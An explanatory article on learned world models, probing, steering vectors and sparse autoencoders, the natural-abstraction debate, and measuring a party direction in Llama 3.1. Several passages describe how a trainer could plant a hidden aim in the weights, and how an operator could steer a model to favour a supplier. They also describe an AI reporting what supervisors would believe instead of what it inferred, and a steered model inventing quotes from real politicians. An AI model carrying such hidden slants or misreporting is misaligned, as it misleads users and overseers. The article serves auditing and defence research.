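# Bias in learned world models, and whether shared representations can be used for manipulation or control

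## Learned world models, representations and what bias in them means

In artificial intelligence, a world model is what a system has learned about how the world is and how it changes. A delivery robot needs a model of where the walls are and what happens when it turns left. A chatbot that gives advice on medicines or elections draws on a model of illnesses, drugs, parties and voters. Both models come from data, which can make a model false or, even if every detail is accurate, slanted towards some groups, parties or firms. Because the model is stored as numbers, someone with the right access may be able to change the system's behaviour by finding the numbers that represent a concept and altering them. Anyone checking such a system needs to know what its model encodes, whether any slant in the model affects the system's decisions, and who could exploit it.

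The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that researchers apply it to video generators, to simulators and to models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

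### From data to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. Each list passes through a stack of layers, which transform it using the model's weights, numbers that stay fixed once training ends. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the data, adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

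Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The model computes them afresh for every input, while its weights stay the same. A representation is the list of activations that encodes an input or a concept at a given layer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights to a landscape of possible behaviours and the activations to the path the model takes through it on one occasion.

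The text used to train language models describes events, actions and their consequences. Zhu argues that a model trained to predict this text may acquire implicit representations of all three, although next-token prediction has no separate target for facts about the world. Training reinforces any regularity that lowers prediction error, and does not distinguish a true one (ice melts when it warms) from a regrettable one (the writers of the text praised one group more than another).

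A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common form, which Ostermann and colleagues describe, developers collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the base model so that its answers score well. A slant in a finished product can therefore come from either stage.

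### Two kinds of world model

The older kind is the learned simulator, a separate part that predicts the next state of an environment so that an agent can plan or train inside it. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, and to a 2018 proposal by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe a core that the varied designs share. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a compact internal state. A transition then produces the next state from that state and, in most designs, a candidate action. Some models also output other things, such as a predicted reward or a reconstructed image.

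An agent can use these parts to plan or to train, and in both cases errors in the simulator carry over into its actions. To plan, it runs the transition forward several steps for a number of possible action sequences, picks the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal, carries out only the first action, observes the real result and plans again. To train, it practises inside the simulator and collects simulated rewards. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 as examples of this second approach, whose agents improve during this phase without interacting with the real environment.

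The other kind of world model is spread through the representations of a model that learned to predict sequences, rather than held in a separate part, and it can be hard to establish whether it exists at all. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on taxi rides through Manhattan, written out as turn-by-turn directions. The street map they reconstructed from the models' outputs bore little resemblance to the real one.

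Two years later Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined one of those networks and found an accurate map inside. From the activations at one layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the encoded position to place the taxi next to its goal. For nearly every intersection they could test, there was at least one ride in which the network's next move was the one that would reach the goal from the edited position. The illegal turns came mostly from long rides unlike the training data, in which the signal for the current position weakened and the signal for another intersection interfered. The earlier paper had therefore described the behaviour correctly but misidentified its cause. However, this was a small model of a city whose true map is known, and there is no comparable map for checking a model's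 representation of, say, party politics.

The evidence for general language models is more conditional. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models can simulate text-based environments well, but only after training on how states follow from actions, and the gains depend on how well that training covered the behaviour in question. Zhu adds that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or distant consequences.

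### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a line in activation space along which a concept, such as political party or gender, varies. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Suppose texts about one political party produce an average activation of (1.6, 1.8), and comparable texts about its rival produce an average of (1.0, 1.0). Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (0.6, 0.8), which is a unit direction because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If a new text has activation h = (2, 1), its score along w is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, so h·w = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

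A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Here it could compute the new text's score and compare it with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, which score 2.4 and 1.4. With the cut-off at 1.9, the probe would narrowly assign the text to the first party.

Steering means changing a model's output by adding a vector to its activations or subtracting one while it runs. Ostermann and colleagues break it into three steps: choose a concept, compute its vector, and add that vector at chosen layers as the model generates text. For example, if the activations are h = (2, 1) and the concept's vector is w = (0.6, 0.8), the concept's score is their dot product, 2. Subtracting 2w from h gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0, and adding 3w to h gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5. Because w has length 1, adding c times w raises the score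 by c.

The effect on other concepts depends on their directions. Let u = (0.8, −0.6) stand for a concept at right angles to w, and v = (1, 0) for one that overlaps with w.

| Activation | Score along w | Score along u | Score along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| h − 2w = (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| h + 3w = (3.8, 3.4) | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Steering along w leaves u unchanged but also shifts v. Such overlap is common in real models because they appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is known as superposition. The estimate of w can also be inaccurate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction computed from limited data may capture other factors that happen to occur alongside the concept. For example, if most of the texts about the first party were speeches, w would partly encode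 speech-making.

The example has two further difficulties. Scores of 0 and 5.0 both lie well outside the range between the two party averages, so the model may never produce the edited activations by itself. The method also assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of that assumption, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all are. Steering needs only the weak version. The strong version has known exceptions, such as the Manhattan network, which encodes the bearing of the taxi's goal as a circle. According to *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), the effect of adding a straight vector is less clear where the geometry is curved.

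### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only look for a concept that somebody thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations instead. It is a network that breaks them into many features, few of them active at once, so that people can inspect them. It rewrites an activation x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total of the f values. The penalty pushes most of them to zero.

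In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that had already gone through post-training. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The reconstruction left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

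People still have to work out what a feature means, and they can get it wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a review of 138 studies, argues that a feature can be useful for prediction or control without being part of how the model normally reaches its answer. It cites a case in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing a direction in its representations. The edit worked by activating a dormant component, through a pathway the model had not used before the edit.

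All of these tools also apply to learned simulators. Challagundla and colleagues reduce probing, overwriting activations and sparse autoencoders to the same few operations: read an activation, overwrite it if needed, and observe what happens.

### Three meanings of bias

In machine learning, "bias" often means the assumptions that a learner needs in order to generalise at all. Any finite set of observations fits countless rules, and something other than the data has to favour one of them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, show how much this matters with transformers that predict the orbits of planets. They built in three plain assumptions: that nearby positions are similar, that small errors should not pile up, and that the next position depends only on the last few. With the first two, the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler did. Only with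 the third did it come to represent forces. None of this is a fault. Without such assumptions the network learns worse physics, and the most anyone can ask is that they suit the subject. (A memory of a few steps would be a poor choice for a model that reads novels.)

A world model is faulty if it misrepresents the facts. Vafa and colleagues had earlier trained a transformer on the same planetary task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), and it predicted trajectories very well. When they fine-tuned it to predict the forces behind the motion, the resulting force law was nonsense. An engineer who relied on that model to calculate the pull on a new satellite would get a wrong answer, and observation could reveal the error.

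A value skew is a systematic lean in a model's representations or outputs towards some groups, parties, firms or aims. For example, a purchasing assistant might compare two suppliers with equal prices, quality and delivery times, and recommend the same one nine times in ten, regardless of the order in which they are listed. The assistant may have every fact right, but nothing about the suppliers supports the preference and the buyer never asked for it. Measurements of the world can't settle such a case, so somebody has to judge what an even-handed assistant would do, and people will disagree about harder examples.

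A model can represent bias without being biased. It needs some representation of a slur, for example, to recognise one and decline to repeat it. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for bias, from open slurs to subtler forms, and changed the model's outputs by manipulating them. But they warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

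### Three meanings of "shared"

Claims that AI systems share representations can refer to quite different situations, and the risk of manipulation differs with them.

Many products may run on one base model. Ostermann and colleagues describe pretrained language models as the basis for a wide range of language tasks, with each developer adapting the same model. A skew in that model can then appear in both a tutoring program and a recruitment tool built by unrelated developers. If two products use identical weights, a direction found in the representations of one also exists in the other, but if the developers have post-trained the model differently, this needs to be checked.

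Separately trained models may also end up with similar representations, but that does not make the representations interchangeable. Suppose that a second two-activation model encodes party just as neatly, but along (−0.8, 0.6). Its internal geometry is the same as the first model's, rotated by a right angle. Adding 3w to its activations would change its party score by 3 × (0.6 × −0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6), which is zero. An attacker would first have to find out how the two spaces line up. A direction, trait or attack found with one model is said to transfer if it also works on another. How similar real models are has to be measured.

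Lastly, people and models may share concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the Manhattan intersections both match something a person would recognise and name. This kind of sharing determines whether an auditor can understand what a probe has found, and whether a manipulator can target "trust in this firm" itself rather than something statistically related to it.

### Who could exploit a representation, and with what access

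The opportunities depend on where a person stands in the making and running of a model.

- Someone who supplies training data needs only a way into the collection: a website that the developer's software copies, or a job writing or rating example answers. This person works blind. They cannot see the activations or choose which direction their material will shift, and the developer may filter it out.
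- Someone who trains the model chooses the data and the objective and changes the weights. That may be the original developer or a company that adapts the model later. This is the position from which to install a planted aim, a goal or slant that ordinary behaviour does not reveal. It stays in the weights and travels with every copy.
- Someone who holds the weights, and can run the model on their own machines, can read every activation, compute directions and steer. Hosting companies are in this position, and so is anyone who downloads a model that its developer has released openly. Steering needs no retraining and leaves the weights as they were. Ostermann and colleagues count that reversibility among its advantages, and they also warn that it makes it harder to establish who is accountable for what a deployed system did.
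- Someone who only writes prompts needs no more than an account, or control of a web page that the system will read. Prompts change activations too, but indirectly, and the results can vary with the wording. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats prompting and steering as two ways to alter the same thing, the weight that a model gives to a concept. For small steering vectors the log-odds of the concept rose roughly in line with the vector's size, and the effect tapered off for larger ones.

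One person can hold several of these positions. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further, and a developer can do everything on the list.

A developer who can read a model's activations can also use that access defensively, to impose a human-set constraint, which limits what the model's representations may contain or how they may affect its outputs. The faults that outside auditors can find also depend on their access. In a black-box audit they see only inputs and outputs, while in a white-box audit they can also read and change the model's internals. For the Manhattan network, the black-box approach produced an incoherent street map and the white-box approach produced an accurate one.

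## The case for shared concepts and the case against them

Before looking for a skew, a checker has to know whether a model has concepts that a person would recognise, and which of them are worth looking for. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have argued about this for years, much of the time on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The optimists want more than a readable model. If an AI has a concept of what people value, its developers might be able to make that concept its goal. In outline, the argument runs:

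1. Capable systems that learn about the same world settle on roughly the same concepts.
2. Human values, or something close enough to stand in for them, are among those concepts.
3. People can find the matching concept in an AI's world model and connect it to whatever part of the system chooses actions.
4. So a developer can define an AI's goal by pointing at a concept, instead of rewarding a measurable stand-in such as clicks or approval.

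### Why different learners might share concepts

The first premise is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. His introduction to the project, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, starts from the physical observation that very little of what happens inside an object affects anything far away. To predict how one gear will turn the next, you need the first gear's angle of rotation but can ignore how its atoms move. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each hair on the cat, but it has to track the cat's position and direction, as would any other animal in its place.

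The hypothesis also requires useful concepts to be spaced apart. Jenner and colleagues point out that a system could track a gear's speed, its temperature, or any weighted mixture of the two. If different minds used slightly different mixtures, they would rarely share a concept exactly. Wentworth claims that this mostly doesn't happen, so an approximate pointer is enough to identify a concept unambiguously. As evidence, he cites how few examples people need to learn a new word.

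Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of this into a theorem. Alice and Bob each model two observations, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about both, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Bob's latent has to account for everything that links the two observations. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent could work out hers, Λ, whichever one Bob happens to use. Her latent must meet two conditions:

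- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting them. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about those of another.

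Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent. Alice's latent is something they have in common, since she can read it off either one, so Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂. Alice's latent follows from both choices only if it is redundant. Natural latents are therefore the only ones Alice can use that are guaranteed to follow from Bob's latent, whichever one he chooses.

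Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the size of the error matters. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither. Two people who each saw one batch would nearly always agree on which side the coin favors.

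Social concepts could easily do worse. Suppose a firm's star rating and its rate of repeat orders are each high half of the time, and they match nine times in ten. There is no exact natural latent, because neither measure allows any certain conclusion about the other. If Alice equates trustworthiness with the rating and Bob equates it with repeat orders, Bob's concept leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, about eight times as much as in the coin example.

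The theorem also assumes that both parties agree on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe. Even then, Wentworth and Lorell note, the two parties have to work out which words refer to which latents. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suspects that the approach is somewhat circular, since it seems to start from the fact that dogs are things and work backwards. The commenter contrasts this with thermodynamics, which began with the observation that heat moves things and arrived at its concepts later.

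Evidence from neural networks is mixed. Jenner and colleagues cite work in which researchers matched up the internal representations of separately trained networks. But they also cite training runs of the language model BERT that generalised differently from one another, and small networks that learned different representations of the same algebra task despite having the same architecture and seeing the data in the same order. How far real models agree has to be measured, and a later section covers this.

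### Whether human values are among the shared concepts

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people could align an AI even if its world model were the only part they could read. People care about abstract things, such as a friend's welfare, while training rewards a system for things that are easy to measure. Developers who could read the world model could specify the abstract things directly.

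Ruthenis also expects the world model to be the most readable part of the AI. The planner and every other component have to look up concepts in it, so it should store them all in one consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model. Developers could then find a concept and retrain the AI to pursue it. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-maker on top of it, which would avoid inheriting any aims the old one had learned, or write a search procedure over the world model by hand.

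Language models did not appear to have a unified world model when Ruthenis wrote. After researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but it did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. It should have done so if it kept all its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis suspects that researchers had partly missed a unified world model that was there, and that a fully unified one may appear only in more capable systems. The Manhattan taxi network gives the first idea some support, since it had an accurate map that its illegal turns had made hard to detect, but a street map is far simpler than everything a chatbot has learned about a city.

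The researcher Beren Millidge expects human values to be among the shared concepts because he thinks they are mostly linguistic. In his account, a child hears which acts people call fair, selfish or brave, and builds up a web of associations from them. The brain's reward system then marks parts of that web as good or bad. Language models learn associations from similar material, so Millidge expects them to acquire human-like concepts of value, and better ones as they get larger. He is less sure that reward-based training makes a model act on those concepts, or that the result would withstand deliberate attempts to exploit it.

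His account also describes a way to manipulate values. Valence spreads between concepts that lie close together, and repetition brings them closer. If a party's name appears often enough beside words that people already like, some of the liking spreads to the party. Millidge thinks that most propaganda works this way, and that any system is vulnerable to it if it keeps learning by prediction and has few direct rewards to correct it. A deployed model with fixed weights no longer learns this way, but it may have already picked up the same associations from its training text.

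### Chairs, justice and ways of sorting people

Several commenters on Ruthenis's post accept much of the case for shared concepts when it comes to simple objects, but doubt it for values. One is very optimistic about finding a readable concept of a chair, but not about "human values", or even "humans" if the word has to cover digital copies of people. This commenter argues that there are several promising ways to learn objects from data, but that the best method for values is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. The commenter's objection to this method is that too many different goals fit the same behaviour.

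Another commenter replies that valence is one of the easiest things to find, even in tiny language networks, because people constantly write about what pleases or annoys them. Both commenters can be right, because a valence signal shows that a writer approves of something, but not whose approval should count or whether the writer was well informed. An AI aimed at that signal would pursue whatever the people who wrote its training text happened to like.

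Ruthenis would accept targets other than "human values", and thinks that corrigibility (roughly, a system's openness to correction) or doing what an instruction's author meant would be more concrete. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth likewise guesses that a user's intention is easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than human values are.

The doubts apply to social concepts generally. A commenter on Wentworth's project introduction argues that a concept is natural only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes, and not on the history of the people using it. The concept of a tree plausibly meets that condition, but the concept of justice is less likely to, because it also reflects human social instincts. Another commenter cites American property law, which traditionally gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made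 that rule impractical, so the legal meaning of owning land changed.

Wentworth accepts that people use different concepts when their needs differ. For example, islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he claims that any two people who do have a concept of snow will have the same one. This works well for snow, but in the aeroplane case everyone knew what land was and disagreed about where ownership should stop, which no physical fact could settle. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises the further worry that a model may have only very fuzzy concepts for the things people care about.

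Ruthenis notes that the same people can be usefully grouped by country, by profession or by political movement, and that nobody can recover one set of categories from another. A commenter adds that a model may give these groupings different weights, and that its training affects which ones it leaves out. For example, a recruitment model that groups applicants mainly by nationality when the job calls for grouping them by trade could make skewed recommendations, even if its picture of each nationality is accurate. Anyone checking a model therefore needs to know which categories it relies on, as well as whether they are correct.

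### What a model predicts and what people would accept

Asking the model may not let a checker avoid all this, because it is hard to distinguish what the model has inferred about the world from what it predicts a person would accept as an answer. This problem is known as eliciting latent knowledge.

An AI running a cold store for vaccines might infer from the power supply and the door log that the vaccines are getting warm, even though the thermometer is stuck at 4 °C. If a supervisor asks whether the vaccines are cold, the AI could answer from that inference or predict what someone reading the thermometer would believe. Both strategies produce the same answer when supervisors have the facts right. But if supervisors believe the faulty thermometer, the labels they supply for training reward the second strategy. Good training scores therefore cannot show that the AI is reporting its own inference,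 and training may even discourage it from doing so.

Ruthenis claims that a fully readable world model would solve this. That seems right, since a reader could look up the temperature directly, but partial tools can still have the problem. A probe trained on human labels may find the direction for "a supervisor would call this true" instead of the direction for "true". A probe for "competent applicant" trained on recruiters' ratings may find only what recruiters think of applicants.

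A concept can also be shared and still be skewed. If firms paid for most of the reviews in a collection, any large batch of those reviews would make the same firms look trustworthy. The resulting concept of a trustworthy firm could come close to meeting both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, and separately trained models could all learn it, because the conditions concern the structure of the observations, not the honesty of the reviewers. In the comments on his project introduction, Wentworth agrees that influential agents can make an otherwise unnatural concept natural by using it, because other people then need it to predict what happens. Convergence between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they all learned from the same writers.

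Millidge reports that when GPT-4 was new, ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubts that anyone had rated such songs during post-training, and suggests that the model had generalised from a broader association between parties and approval. However, he had not seen the training data, and a few prompts to one product aren't enough to rule out other explanations.

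### A pointer works for whoever sets it

If the hopeful argument is right, developers could aim an AI at a concept. Wentworth's version of the plan is to find the internal concept for "whatever alignment target we want to use", find the internal process that searches for ways to reach goals, and set that process on the concept. These steps don't require the target to be good, so anyone with the same tools and the same access to the weights could replace the developer's target of "the user's intention" with "this company's profits". Ruthenis concedes a version of this point, writing that an AI aligned to the intentions of whoever gives it orders is potentially dangerous.

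The procedure may not work at all, whoever uses it. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal expects capable models to consider only a limited number of plans and to rely mostly on the learned habits that produce them. Another argues that a chess program's shortcuts for winning would be little help if its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that people can be retargeted, and gives the example of a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates.

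A manipulator, though, can succeed without redirecting the whole system. Strengthening the link between one supplier and reliability may be enough to make a purchasing assistant favour that supplier. The concepts involved, such as a firm, a party or a named person, are fairly concrete, so on the commenters' own reasoning they should be much easier to find than human values. Manipulation also requires less precision. Wentworth warns that aiming a superintelligence at almost the right target would be disastrous, but a supplier can gain a few extra contracts without a perfect definition of reliability. Partial progress in interpretability could therefore make targeted manipulation possible well before it makes AI systems safe to aim.

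The reply is that partial progress also helps defenders. A commenter on the same post points out that weak tools can help with oversight even though they can't be used to retarget a search. Just knowing that certain neurons are active may reveal that a system is thinking about making pathogens during an unrelated task. Likewise, a checker who can read the system's concept of a supplier can look for activity in it when the supplier should be irrelevant.

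How much shared concepts help a defender depends on access and timing. The defender has to choose which of a great many concepts to monitor, and a manipulator needs only one that was left out. An auditor who examined a stored copy of the model would miss a steering vector the operator adds later. If outside checkers can see only inputs and outputs, better interpretability mainly benefits developers, hosts and anyone else who has the weights.

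Some of this can be tested. Researchers could train the same model several times and compare how consistently it represents chairs, political parties and fairness, which would show where the first two premises start to fail. They could also set up cases in which human labellers are wrong and the model has enough information to be right, then check whether a probe follows the labellers or the model. A contest could test the balance between attack and defence. One team would slant a model's choices, and a second would look for the slant without knowing what it was, while the organisers varied how much of the model the second team could see. If the second team finds most slants with reasonable effort when it has full access, and few when it doesn't, then readable concepts favour the defender only where checkers have that access. If full access makes little difference to the second team but makes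 slanting much easier, readable concepts favour the manipulator.

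## Finding skewed values in a model's representations

Researchers found social bias in word embeddings, a kind of learned representation, years before chatbots came into wide use. A word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar lists.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted the list for "he" from the list for "she" and did the same with similar pairs to get a gender direction. Job titles fell along it, with "nurse" and "receptionist" towards the female end and "captain" and "philosopher" towards the male end. They then removed the gender component from words that have no gender by definition, using the same arithmetic as the earlier worked example, where subtracting 2w reduced a party score to zero.

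In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. Instead of speed, Caliskan and colleagues used a score for each word, calculated as its average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. Flowers scored above insects, and names common among white Americans scored above names common among Black Americans.

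The gender associations of job titles also matched the real share of women in those jobs, so part of what the embedding had learned was accurate. But a recruitment tool that used the embedding to rank applicants would reproduce the existing imbalance in its recommendations.

Deleting the gender direction hid much of the bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found in *Lipstick on a Pig* that words that had leaned female still clustered together after the deletion, as did words that had leaned male, and that a classifier could still tell the two groups apart. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist". Someone who measured only the gender direction would have wrongly concluded that the embedding was unbiased.

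### From a suspicion to a direction

Language models need a longer procedure, because their representations change with the text and from layer to layer.

1. Choose the value and decide what will count as evidence of it. A "party" label could record an author's membership, votes or opinions, and the probe will learn whichever of these the labels track.
2. Collect texts that differ in that value and are otherwise as alike as possible in topic, length, date and style.
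3. Run every text through the model, save the activations at each layer, and train one probe per layer. Checkers often use the activations for the last token, which can draw on the whole text.
4. Test each probe on texts that it did not train on.
5. Pick a layer where the probe does well and change the activations along its direction while the model writes. Compare the result with what the model writes when left alone.

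A common measure for the fourth step is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen text from the other. Suppose two Republican texts score 0.3 and 0.1, and two Democratic texts score 0.2 and −0.1. The Republican text scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

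The fifth step is necessary because a probe can find information that the model never uses. Even a direction that changes the wording of an answer may have no effect on real decisions. Checking for that effect requires a separate test, the sensitivity audit described in the next section.

### A party direction in Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, applied this procedure to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small post-trained model whose weights Meta has released. She used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress, each labelled with its author's party. When she asked the model directly to name the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of the tweets. Many of the tweets gave little indication of party, such as one senator's annual "Happy Festivus".

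The probes' AUC rose from 0.53, near chance, in the first few of the model's 32 layers to above 0.92 by layer 14. Tam chose to work at layer 18, where the party direction was stable and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output.

Tam's papers give two AUCs for the layer 18 probe, 0.935 and 0.945. She got the lower figure by cross-validation, splitting the tweets into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. She got the higher figure by scoring the tweets along the finished direction. These apparently include tweets that helped to determine the direction, which would raise the AUC slightly. Tam calls the cross-validated figure more conservative, and it is the better one to quote.

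Even 0.935 may be too high. Members of Congress tweet often, and if one member's tweets appear in both the training and test data, a probe can do well by recognizing that member's phrasing. Tam does not say whether she kept each member's tweets together when splitting the data. Testing the probe on members who were absent from its training data would show whether this inflated the score.

The simplest way to find a direction, subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, did much worse, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model represents party along several dimensions, but the gap could also appear when a single direction is enough. For example, a model's first activation might be a party signal (+1 or −1) plus a topic signal between −5 and 5, and its second activation the topic signal alone. If both parties cover the same topics, their averages differ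 only in the first activation, so the subtraction method relies on that activation, where topic varies much more than party. A probe can learn to subtract the second activation from the first, which leaves only the party signal and still uses just one direction.

Tam then steered the model as it continued 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects. The steering was strong, at 15–30% of the length of the activation vector. When steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by praising universal coverage. When steered right, it wrote that the policy would "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to a real Republican congressman. In several such cases, the model attributed statements to real politicians and doctors, and Tam could find no source for the statements.

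She describes these changes as systematic and predictable, but her examples are less consistent. The leftward and rightward pushes both produced opposition to repealing Obamacare. When the topic was adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea more popular on the left, the leftward push produced a warning from Barack Obama, and the rightward push produced an argument that a larger court would be constitutional. She acknowledges in her second paper that steering sometimes produced left-leaning text where she expected right-leaning text, and vice versa.

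Removing the party component did not reliably produce neutral text either. The model wrote a bland biography of Bernie Sanders, but it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that the political lean may be spread through the weights or lie partly along other directions, or that later layers may rebuild it. Gonen and Goldberg found something similar in word embeddings.

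The direction also affected answers to some questions that aren't overtly political. When asked for good places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle under a leftward push, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa under a rightward one. Its advice on cars and home energy stayed much the same. Someone who tests a party direction only on questions about party politics would miss effects like the change in recommended cities.

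### What post-training did to the party scores

In a second paper, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the Instruct model with its base model. She gave both models 84 sentence openings, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is", and scored their layer 18 activations along the direction from the first study.

| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
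| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Different autoencoder features active | 706 | 244 |

The Instruct model also wrote differently from the base model. Given an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the Foundation's own voice. It also used "we" when writing about the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The Instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

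Tam also looked at five features from a sparse autoencoder that respond to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. In the base model, they were occasionally active. One responded to abortion and the ACLU, but also to a healthy breakfast and buying a car. In the Instruct model, all five were at zero on all 84 prompts.

Tam acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the probe came from the Instruct model. A base-model score of 1.253 therefore doesn't necessarily mean "very Republican" in the base model's representations. The base model's activations may vary more along the probe's direction for reasons unrelated to party. A second probe, trained on the base model's activations, would show how much of the narrowing concerns party.

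The layout of the prompts may also matter. In the first paper, the Instruct model continues the unfinished sentence, while in the second it starts a new answer, as a chatbot would. Steering could have caused this difference. But if Tam put the second study's prompts in a chat template, they would all end in the same tokens. Scores read from the last token would then cluster together regardless of how post-training had changed the model's representation of party.

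The inactivity of the five features is also weaker evidence than it seems. Tam identified them in the first paper from the Instruct model's own activations, so they do become active when that model processes congressional tweets. The second study found only that 84 short openings did not activate them.

### Why a score of 0.169 is not a Republican lean

Positive scores indicate Republican text, so a cluster around 0.169 looks like a mild lean to the right. It is even higher than the score of the average Republican tweet, 0.080. Yet the answers themselves were balanced. Tam used the autoencoder to split the average score into its parts:

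0.169 ≈ 0.114 (constant) + 0.041 (active features) + 0.013 (reconstruction error)

The constant is the b in the autoencoder formula given earlier. Tam interprets it as the average position of congressional tweets, which can't be quite right. The constant is 0.114, but Democratic tweets averaged −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, so the overall average must lie between those two numbers. This doesn't affect her main point, because the same constant is added to every score, including the one for steak, so it carries no information about how the model treats any particular subject.

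The active features nearly cancel out, with 0.232 in the Republican direction and 0.191 in the Democratic. About four-fifths of the difference comes from a single feature, which responds to numbered points, cited statistics and formal investigative language. The tweets that activated it most covered subjects from fentanyl to civil rights, and 18 came from Republicans and 2 from Democrats. Post-training taught the model to write in this style about nearly everything, so its formatting makes it score as slightly Republican.

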